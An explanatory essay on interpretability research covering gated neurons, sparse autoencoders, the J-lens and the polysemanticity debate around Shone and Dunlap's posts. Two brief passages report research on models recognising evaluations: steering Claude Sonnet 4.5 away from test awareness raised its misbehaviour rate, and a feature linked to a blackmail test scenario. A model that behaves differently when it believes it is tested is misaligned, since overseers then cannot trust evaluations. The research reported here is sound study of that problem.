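# Shone and Dunlap's replies to three objections against interpreting individual neurons

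## What a neuron is in a language model, and why researchers turned away from neurons

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into components simple enough for a person to understand. In a language model, the most obvious components are the neurons, small units that do much of the arithmetic inside each layer. The field started with neurons, but from about 2023 much of it moved to other units. On 23 November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap argued in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. Their post appeared on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They answer three objections to studying neurons one at a time. The objections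 and replies depend on how a neuron computes its output and where that output goes.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, uses vectors with 4,096 entries and has 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

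A layer computes something from the vector that comes into it and adds the result back to that vector, in two steps. First, an attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its result. Then a feed-forward block, which researchers call the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately and adds its own result. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities for the next token.

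Each block adds its output to the token's vector, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and one term from each block in each layer. A researcher can pick out one term and ask what the scores would be without it. But later layers compute from the running total, so a term that layer 5 adds also changes what the layers after it add. The model also rescales the vector before each block and again before the final scoring, so the effect of one term depends partly on the size of all the others.

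### Inside one neuron

The MLP's term is itself the sum of one part from each of its neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model in the first figure of Shone and Dunlap's post, each layer has 14,336 neurons, 3.5 times the number of entries in the residual stream. The model's 32 layers have 458,752 neurons in total, and Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to describe each of them in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*.

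In older networks, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero, so its output is never negative. The class notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) give an example in which inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 produce an output of 0.666.

Current language models mostly use a gated neuron, and here the sign gets more interesting. Three vectors define it, g, u and w, each with as many entries as the residual stream. For a token whose vector is x, the neuron's activation is

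a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream. The dot in g·x means that one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large and positive when x points along g, near zero when the two directions have nothing to do with each other, and negative when x points the opposite way. SiLU is a fixed curve, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z it is almost z itself, for large negative z it is almost zero, and in between it dips a little below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. So the first factor acts as a gate. Unless x contains enough of the direction g, the activation stays small.

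Shazeer proposed this design, called SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use it, and Google's Gemma models use a close relative with a slightly different curve. In code, each layer stores its neurons' g vectors in a matrix called the "gate projection", their u vectors in the "up projection" and their w vectors in the "down projection" (*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models*, 2024). A neuron's output vector w is one column of the down projection.

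Training fixes all three vectors. After that, w is the same for every text the model processes, and only the number a varies from token to token. A neuron can therefore directly move the residual stream only along a single line, forwards or backwards, by a larger or smaller amount.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) illustrates the two factors with an invented example. Suppose g is the direction for "a verb comes next", while u and w are both the direction for the word "review". If a verb is due and "review" is already a candidate, both factors are positive and the neuron adds more of "review". If a verb is due but the stream points away from "review", the second factor is negative and the neuron pushes the stream further away. If the stream points strongly against a verb, the gate is shut and the neuron adds almost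 nothing. Real neurons are often less tidy. In the weights of 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons in which g and u are nearly at right angles and yet seem to stand for the same concept. They call this double checking, because the neuron responds strongly only when two separate tests for the same concept both give large values.

A neuron can be strongly active and still subtract its output vector. For example, suppose the residual stream has only three entries, x = (2, 1, −1), and ignore the rescaling. Let g = (1, 1, 0), u = (−1, 1, 1) and w = (0.1, 0, −0.2).

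- The gate: g·x = 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and SiLU(3) = 2.86, so the gate is open.
- The second factor: u·x = −2 + 1 − 1 = −2.
- The activation: a = 2.86 × (−2) = −5.72.
- What the neuron adds: −5.72 × w = (−0.57, 0, 1.14).

The stream goes from (2, 1, −1) to (1.43, 1, 0.14). If the last entry of x changes from −1 to 3, the gate stays the same, but u·x becomes 2 and the same neuron adds 5.72 × w. The table shows these two cases and two more in which the gate is slightly negative.

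| g·x | SiLU(g·x) | u·x | Activation a | Added to the stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 × w |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.72 × w |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.54 × w |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | 0.54 × w |

The sign of the activation is not enough to tell whether the gate is open, because a positive value can come from two positive factors or from two negative ones. Only in the first case can the gate's factor be large. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which SiLU's small negative values clearly matter, so treating SiLU as zero for every negative input, and thus ignoring the bottom two rows, would miss part of what these neurons do.

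Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a real example of the second row. Shone and Dunlap show that it adds the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. Anyone who took the w in the weights as the neuron's contribution would get the sign wrong.

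The minus sign has no meaning of its own, though. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both u and w also flips the sign of the activation a, so the product a·w stays the same. Whether "John" lies along w or −w is therefore an accident of training, and a negative activation does not show that the neuron is suppressing anything.

A neuron's positive and negative activations may each have their own use. Choi and colleagues therefore collect separate text samples for the most positive and most negative activations of every neuron. One of their neurons reaches its most negative values on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive values on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". For other neurons, the two sets of samples are harder to relate to each other.

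### Ablation

A neuron that fires on passages about snow may not affect what the model does with them. Researchers usually test this by ablation. They run the model again with the neuron's activation set to zero, or to another fixed value such as its average, and see how the output changes. In the numerical example above, ablating the neuron would leave the stream at (2, 1, −1).

Feucht and Bau describe two ablations in image models. In a network that classifies scenes, removing a single unit for snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off twenty units for trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from the output. In a larger ablation, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations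 on each pass through a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations.

A large drop after an ablation is good evidence that the model was using the neuron, but no drop is harder to interpret, because other neurons may have added much the same thing.

### What researchers used in place of neurons

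Early results with neurons were encouraging, mostly in image models, where researchers found units that lined up with recognisable objects. Later they found units that did not. The most famous of these, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which did much to set the field's direction, that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

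If superposition is right, the sensible thing is to recover the combinations, and this is what a sparse autoencoder is for. It is a second network, which researchers train on recordings of the first one's activity. It takes a vector h from inside the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions d, usually with many more directions than h has entries. Each direction is a learned feature. On any one token, nearly all the weights f are zero. In the simplest version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. Training requires no labels, but it does require a large sample of the model's activity and a separate run for each place in the model that one wants to study. The formula is also only approximate,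 and the analysis leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

A transcoder has the same sort of dictionary, but it takes the vector that goes into an MLP and learns to predict the vector that the MLP adds. Researchers can use it in place of the MLP to trace a computation through a few active features instead of thousands of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it must be trained but needs no labels. Both tools are widely used. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of models, hosts a suite of sparse autoencoders and transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 3 models.

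Probes and steering vectors require fewer resources, and each targets one concept that the researcher chooses beforehand. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a passage is in German (Feucht and Bau's example). Researchers train this probe on passages labeled as German or not German. If it succeeds on new passages, the activity contained that information, though the model may not have been using it.

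A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream, or subtract from it, to change what the model does. They commonly compute it by running the model on two contrasting sets of examples and taking the difference between the average activity on each, so this method also needs examples that somebody has sorted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a successful use on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, in part because it was good at recognising tests. When a team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being under evaluation, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

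The newest tools are separate language models that describe activity in words. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, also on Neuronpedia, are an example. This approach requires training a second language model, and someone has to check its descriptions.

Neurons, like learned features, can be described in words, and Choi and colleagues did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method collects the text excerpts on which a neuron's activation is most extreme and has a language model propose 25 descriptions. Another model then uses each description alone to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts, and the method keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. On a sample of 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions averaged a correlation of 0.61, against 0.55 for those of a human expert. Describing all the neurons cost about $21,000, or 4.6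 cents per neuron. Describing learned features does not have to cost more. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, put the cost of describing 1.5 million features of the older model GPT-2 at $1,300, with one of the Llama models writing the descriptions. But researchers must first train a dictionary to get those features, whereas a neuron's vectors g, u and w come with the model.

That advantage matters little if neurons can't be interpreted, but by 2026 several groups, including one at Goodfire, had begun to suspect that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had supposed. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

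### Three objections and two changes of approach

Shone and Dunlap trace the move away from neurons to three observations, each of which leads to an objection. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, so it may not stand for any one thing. A model appears to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers may not be comparable. And facts appear to be spread over many neurons, so it may not be possible to read or edit a fact in any small set of them.

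Their replies depend on studying neurons differently in two respects. Much of the earlier work explained a neuron by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap also look at what it contributes to the model's output, by reading the vector a·w with the J-lens, a method that translates a vector inside the model into tokens. The "John" neuron shows what this can add. Choi and colleagues' automated description of when it activates does not mention John. This is unsurprising because their procedure examines only the input text, and they acknowledge that it leaves out how the rest of the model uses the result. A passage about password cracking and a passage about the Gospels have the same next token, "John", but little in common as inputs.

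The other change is that Shone and Dunlap test each interpretation by intervening in the model. Sometimes they use ablation, and sometimes they take what a neuron adds in its own layer and add it at a different layer. The second method bears directly on the second objection. A vector from layer 10 should have roughly the same effect when added at layer 20 if the layers share a common set of directions, but a different effect or none if each layer represents concepts in its own way.

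## Reading a neuron by what it adds to the model's output

One can interpret a neuron by the texts that make it fire or by the output vector w that it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The texts show the context, and w is the steering vector. The texts and w can suggest different interpretations of the same neuron.

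### What makes a neuron fire

Choi and colleagues automatically generate each neuron's description from the passages where its activation is most extreme. The activations predicted from these descriptions have an average correlation of 0.61 with the real ones. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the real activations.

The result also depends on which texts the researchers use. If the texts contain no French, the top passages can't show that a neuron fires on French. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier findings that automated explanations change with the dataset and often fit poorly.

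Even an accurate description of the passages can miss what the activation does in the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the paper that introduced the J-lens. Their example is a sparse autoencoder feature, but the same thing can happen with a neuron. The feature's top passages are technical prose about neutron capture by bismuth-209, a graph-algorithms conference in Tallinn and a measurement of the Hubble constant. A reader would probably label the feature "technical exposition". The J-lens, applied to the feature's direction, gives "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature fires on hoax and April Fools science papers, and also on an artificial test scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the feature in that scenario, the number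 of runs in which the model remarked that it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

### From an output vector to a list of tokens

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, w is a list of 4,096 numbers, which a reader can't interpret directly. After its last layer, the model applies a matrix, W_U, that turns vectors of this length into token scores. W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector.

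The logit lens applies W_U directly to a vector from the middle of the model. (A logit is a score before the model converts it into a probability.) According to the tutorial *The logit lens*, the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020 to read the residual stream at every layer. Researchers have also used it on weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites earlier work in which the output vectors of MLP layers promoted recognisable concepts when projected onto the vocabulary.

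The logit lens measures a neuron's direct contribution to the final scores. The stream carries the term a·w to the end of the model, so this contribution is W_U(a·w), apart from the last rescaling. But this leaves out how later layers respond to the term, which they might amplify, cancel or turn into something else. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that only the last layers have to line up with W_U. Earlier layers may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next step of the computation.

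The J-lens includes these responses, at least approximately. Suppose a researcher changes the stream at layer ℓ by a small vector δ. The final vector then changes by roughly

(∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ) δ

where h_ℓ is the stream at the output of layer ℓ. The matrix in front of δ is a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of change in entry j at layer ℓ.

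Since each layer adds its result to its input, the Jacobian of a single layer is I + F, where the identity matrix I is the part that passes through unchanged and F is the layer's response. Ignoring effects on other tokens, the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the end is the product of these matrices for the layers in between. Near the end of the model, the product has few factors and is usually close to I, so the logit lens works well there.

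The Jacobian is different for every text. On one prompt, it mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model produce some word with the particular use that the prompt makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they took an average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average runs over token positions t, over the same and all later positions t′ in the text, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Including later positions matters because attention can carry what the model writes at one token to the tokens after it. The full readout is

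lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's own final rescaling and softmax converts scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity, this is the logit lens.

One reads a neuron in layer ℓ by replacing h_ℓ with w and sorting the tokens by score. The rescaling removes the vector's length, so the list shows the direction in which the neuron pushes the output but not how strongly.

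The matrices need to be computed only once per model. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, this takes one forward pass and one backward pass per entry of the residual stream for each prompt. Reading a vector then takes a single matrix multiplication. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an independent replication called *jspace-lenses* offers the matrices for download, with one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix per layer.

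### A worked example

Suppose that the stream has two entries and ignore the rescaling. Let w = (1, 0), let the row of W_U for "car" be (1, 0), and let the row for "John" be (0, 1). Let J swap the two entries:

J = [0 1; 1 0]

One way to get this matrix is J = I + F with F = [−1 1; 1 −1]. The later layers cancel what the neuron wrote in the first entry and write the same amount into the second. The table gives the scores for an activation of 2 and for an activation of −2.

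| Activation | Added to the stream | Logit lens: "car" | Logit lens: "John" | J-lens: "car" | J-lens: "John" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

This is a "car" neuron according to the logit lens and a "John" neuron according to the J-lens. The J-lens is right about the model's output, because "car" never reaches the final layer. A negative activation makes "John" less likely. If w were (−1, 0), a negative activation would instead promote "John", as happens with the neuron in Shone and Dunlap's first figure.

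To know whether to read w or −w, a researcher therefore has to run the model on text.

The J-lens can also provide some evidence about the input side without any text. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to transcoder features, which have one vector for detecting their input and another for writing their output, much as a neuron has g and u for input and w for output. For one feature, the input vector gave the word for water in several languages and common French words such as "avec" and "une". The output vector gave "eau", French for water. This suggests that the feature detects the concept of water in a French context and starts writing the French word. They found similar features for "amour" and "jeu". One can apply the same procedure to a neuron's vectors.

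### How Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens

A list of plausible tokens is weak evidence, because people are good at finding a story in a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for which they knew in advance which unstated concept the model had to work out. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs the concept of a spider, which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They made six sets of these prompts, covering multi-step facts, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and typos. For each prompt, they picked one token position and checked whether the unstated concept was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k values.

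The J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets, by a modest margin on multi-step facts and associations and by a large one on the others. The tuned lens came last. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a more reliable logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It uses a map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction, and it tends to give the answer where the other two lenses give the step before it.

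The model might still not use the directions that the lens picks out, so the researchers also intervened on them. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are directions in the stream, one for each token. Take the directions for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix V, and find the coefficients c that best express the current vector h in terms of them. Then exchange the two coefficients and put the result back:

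h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ(c) is c with its two entries exchanged. Everything in h outside these two directions stays as it was. After this swap, the model's top answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap moved the matching answer to first place in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens succeeded less often.

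Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is what we would expect if the model determines the animal first and then the number of legs. If the "spider" direction simply had some "8" mixed into it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping along the J-lens directions brought a different item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then built a vector for each concept without using the lens, from the model's average activity when asked about that concept, and split it into a part that 16 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swaps along it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for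 the remainder, even though all swaps were the same size.

I take the lesson to be double-edged.

Directions that the lens can read influence what the model names far more than expected for their size, but most of the activity associated with a concept lies outside them.

The swaps also fail more often for some kinds of item than for others. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the country, month, animal or number word in a prompt with another of its kind, to see whether the model would give the new item's capital, language and so on. It did in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, and none of the 48 between number words did. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions it uses for them don't match the directions for the number tokens.

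### From whole activations to single neurons

These tests used Claude models and mostly examined the whole residual stream, not the output vectors of single neurons. A measurement by Gurnee and colleagues gives reason for caution about those vectors. They fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of its response with that for random directions. The response to J-lens directions rose to roughly ten times the random level in the middle layers, while the response to neurons' output vectors stayed close to the random level in all layers. A typical neuron therefore does not write along the directions that later MLPs amplify most, although some individual neurons may.

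The sorted list also has a top token even when the vector has nothing to do with tokens, so the top token means little unless a few tokens score far above the rest. Most of the learned features that Gurnee and colleagues examined had flat score distributions, and the top tokens of those features had no evident connection to what the features responded to. One such feature fires on the loop variable in a decrementing for-loop. A neuron that responds to something like this could be understandable from its inputs and still give a meaningless list.

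Some evidence suggests that the lens works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave that model and three others passages in various languages, with a rule to apply to the language's name. In all four models, the hidden language ranked higher in the J-lens when the model had to identify it than when the prompt supplied a value for the rule. This evidence is again about activations, not neurons.

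### Limits of the method

The J-lens averages first-order effects, and both the averaging and the first-order approximation can mislead. Suppose a neuron's output raises the score of "John" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average is zero, so "John" will not appear in the list, although the neuron affects its score every time it fires. The first-order approximation is a problem for strong activations because a Jacobian describes the response to a small change, and a large a·w may open or shut gates in later layers that a small one would not.

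The list can contain only single tokens, so a reader has to guess the rest of a longer word. On a transcript about blackmail, the lens gave "black", and on a question that depended on photosynthesis, it gave "phot". The list also doesn't show how the tokens are related if, for example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together.

The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because the lens works poorly there or because early layers contain little that words could name. If the same proportion holds for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, readouts from about the first ten of its 32 layers would be mostly noise.

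Raw scores from different layers are not always comparable. Mazaheri points out that two networks can compute the same function but have different matrices J_ℓ. For example, one network's stream at layer ℓ could be twice as large as the other's, with the later layers adjusted so that the final vector is the same. The first network's J_ℓ would then be half the size of the second's. The ranking of tokens would not change, because the rescaling in the readout removes any common factor. J_ℓ w would not change either, because the neuron's output vector w doubles along with the stream. But if a researcher scaled every w to length 1 and then compared raw scores across layers, the scores would partly reflect the arbitrary scale of each layer's stream.

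Rank doesn't measure importance either. In Mazaheri's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, three components moved the readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4. If "John" tops a neuron's list, that is a reason to ablate the neuron on prompts about John, because the list alone doesn't show how much the neuron affects the answer.

### Attempts to repair the lens

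Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to handle words of more than one token. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, then derived a direction for the word from the model's average activity just before it. On 126 multi-step prompts, the template lens found missing concepts about equally well whether they were one token long or four, while the J-lens got much worse as the words got longer. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

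The J++ lens deals with noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy Jacobians at some token positions corrupt the plain average. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combine these with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. They also change the backward pass, using a method from an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filter out spurious tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either of its predecessors. Learning the weights requires tasks with known intermediate steps, so the lens now needs labels, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note. The lens still uses one matrix per layer, so it is still an average, and it still outputs a list of single tokens.

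Petrowitsch and colleagues' test is the closest to reading neurons because it reads directions taken from weights. They trained hidden behaviours into copies of Qwen3.5-4B, found the directions in which training had changed the weights most, and checked how high each lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank when they combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++ lens improved the combined rank in all 12 settings and put such a word in the top ten in 11. So when the original J-lens lists the same token for many unrelated neurons, the token may well come from the lens rather than the neurons.

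## The first objection: one neuron responds to unrelated inputs

According to the first objection, neurons often fire on several unrelated kinds of input, and a unit that does this has no single meaning, so neurons are the wrong units for explaining a model. Researchers have collected a lot of evidence since 2020, and most of it concerns the first premise. Shone and Dunlap dispute the second premise, that a unit which fires on unrelated inputs has no single meaning.

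### Cats, cars and dogs

The standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether cats and cars share some subtle shape that activates it, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly. The images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that looked like a common shape.

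Olah and colleagues cared about this because they were tracing circuits, the weighted connections through which one layer's neurons drive the next. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can study separately. But after studying neurons for thousands of hours, they thought that the typical neuron was understandable and that those with several meanings were the obstacle.

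They also suggested a cause. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping an equally pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Sharing neurons would free some for other work, and later layers could still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

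Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks that they misread it. Nobody doubts that the old neuron fires on both cats and cars, but the reason is disputed. No later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, but at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons growing to cover neighbouring inputs. For example, one neuron began with the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and ended up also firing on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is a working hypothesis, but it removes the best-known circuit-level evidence for superposition in an image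 model.

### How superposition would work

The theory of superposition comes mainly from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues. They trained very small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them, with a ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) at the end. If many features are active at once, the network does best by keeping only the two most important. If each feature is rarely active, it can keep all five by giving them directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

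The geometry is simple enough to check by hand. The five directions are 72° apart, and the dot product of each direction with the stored vector recovers the corresponding feature.

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, subtracting 0.31 and then applying the ReLU leaves only feature 1, which is correct. In the second row, the same procedure leaves only feature 2, which isn't active. The scheme therefore works when features are sparse but fails when certain pairs of features are active at the same time.

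If feature 1 points along the axis of the first of the two stored numbers, that number is 1.00 when feature 1 is active, 0.31 when feature 2 or 5 is active, and −0.81 when feature 3 or 4 is active. Anyone studying this number alone would find that it responds to all five features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes, for general readers, a larger version with 400 features and 30 neurons. When the data was dense, each neuron represented one feature, so the network learned only 30 of the 400. As the features became rarer, every three neurons represented four features, and then every two represented three.

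This is still the textbook account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and adds that this is not necessarily a failure of training. It also notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

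But a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the easiest one to picture, two neurons represent two features, which lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are no more features than neurons, and the features are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The first neuron still fires on both. The toy models show that superposition can arise in training, but they don't show that it explains the polysemantic neurons in a large language model.

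### The evidence from language models

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. This is about the smallest language model in which single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

To find out how typical such neurons are, one member of the team rated neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the passages where they fire most strongly, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The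 study was small, with one rater and 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features, but the gap is large.

In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the procedure. A language model wrote each explanation and tested it by using it to predict the neuron's activations, much as in Choi and colleagues' later work. According to Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap also cite Gurnee and colleagues (2023) for neurons that fire on unrelated inputs, and Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) for explanations that change with the dataset.

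These studies relied mainly on inputs, although Bricken and colleagues also looked at outputs. They gave Claude a token and an explanation of a neuron, and asked whether the neuron should make that token more likely. Half of the tokens came from the top of the neuron's output list and half were random, so guessing would score 50%. Claude averaged 58% for neurons and 74% on the same test for features.

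I don't think that is very strong evidence that neurons' outputs are mixed too, because the explanations came from inputs and the test measures whether they predict the output. Suppose a neuron always promotes "John" and its explanation is "security software and scripture". Claude would be unlikely to pick "John" from that explanation, so the neuron would score badly even though its output is uniform.

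One neuron in their model does seem to have a mixed output. It fires on several non-English languages, and the tokens it promotes most include both Russian and Korean ones. The model has no later layers to transform what the neuron adds, so these tokens show its effect fairly directly.

### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who knew only these two contexts would probably call the neuron polysemantic, with one meaning related to computer security and another related to the Bible.

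In both cases, though, the neuron adds a positive multiple of −w, so a single label, "adds the name John", covers both prompts.

A neuron like this makes sense in a model that learns by predicting the next token, because one neuron can help in any context where the same word comes next. Cammarata describes a similar case, a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", but the labelling tool didn't detect this because it used only the preceding text.

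The idea of interpreting units by their effects is not new, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. One of their learned features fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on "special" and "this". The feature promotes nouns such as "denominator", which explains why it responds to these seemingly unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap apply the same idea to the neurons of a much larger model and try to measure how often it works.

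If this approach usually works, it solves part of the problem Olah and colleagues have with circuits. When a neuron has five kinds of input but one output, and the next neuron has five meanings, a researcher has five connections to consider instead of 25.

This reply is harder to apply to the cat-and-car neuron. An image classifier doesn't predict a next word, and none of its classes covers both cats and cars, so the two kinds of image have no obvious shared output like "John". Later layers have to use other neurons to tell cats from cars.

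### What the 1% counts

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also say that "few neurons" do this, but the figure measures the share of cases, not the share of neurons.

Because w is fixed, a neuron whose w promotes both "John" and "tomato" promotes both whenever it fires with the right sign. If we judge by output vectors alone, every such case counts as mixed, so the neuron's weight in the count depends on how often it is sampled. Suppose 50 of 1,000 neurons are mixed, and each clean neuron contributes five cases for every one from a mixed neuron. The sample then has 50 mixed cases out of 4,800, or about 1%, even though 5% of the neurons are mixed. But a neuron that fires on many kinds of input might well fire more often than its neighbours, and then the share of mixed cases would overstate the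 share of mixed neurons.

If the 1% is a share of neurons, about 4,600 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have mixed outputs. That matters little when judging whether neurons are generally a sensible unit, but it matters more when checking that one particular neuron has no second effect.

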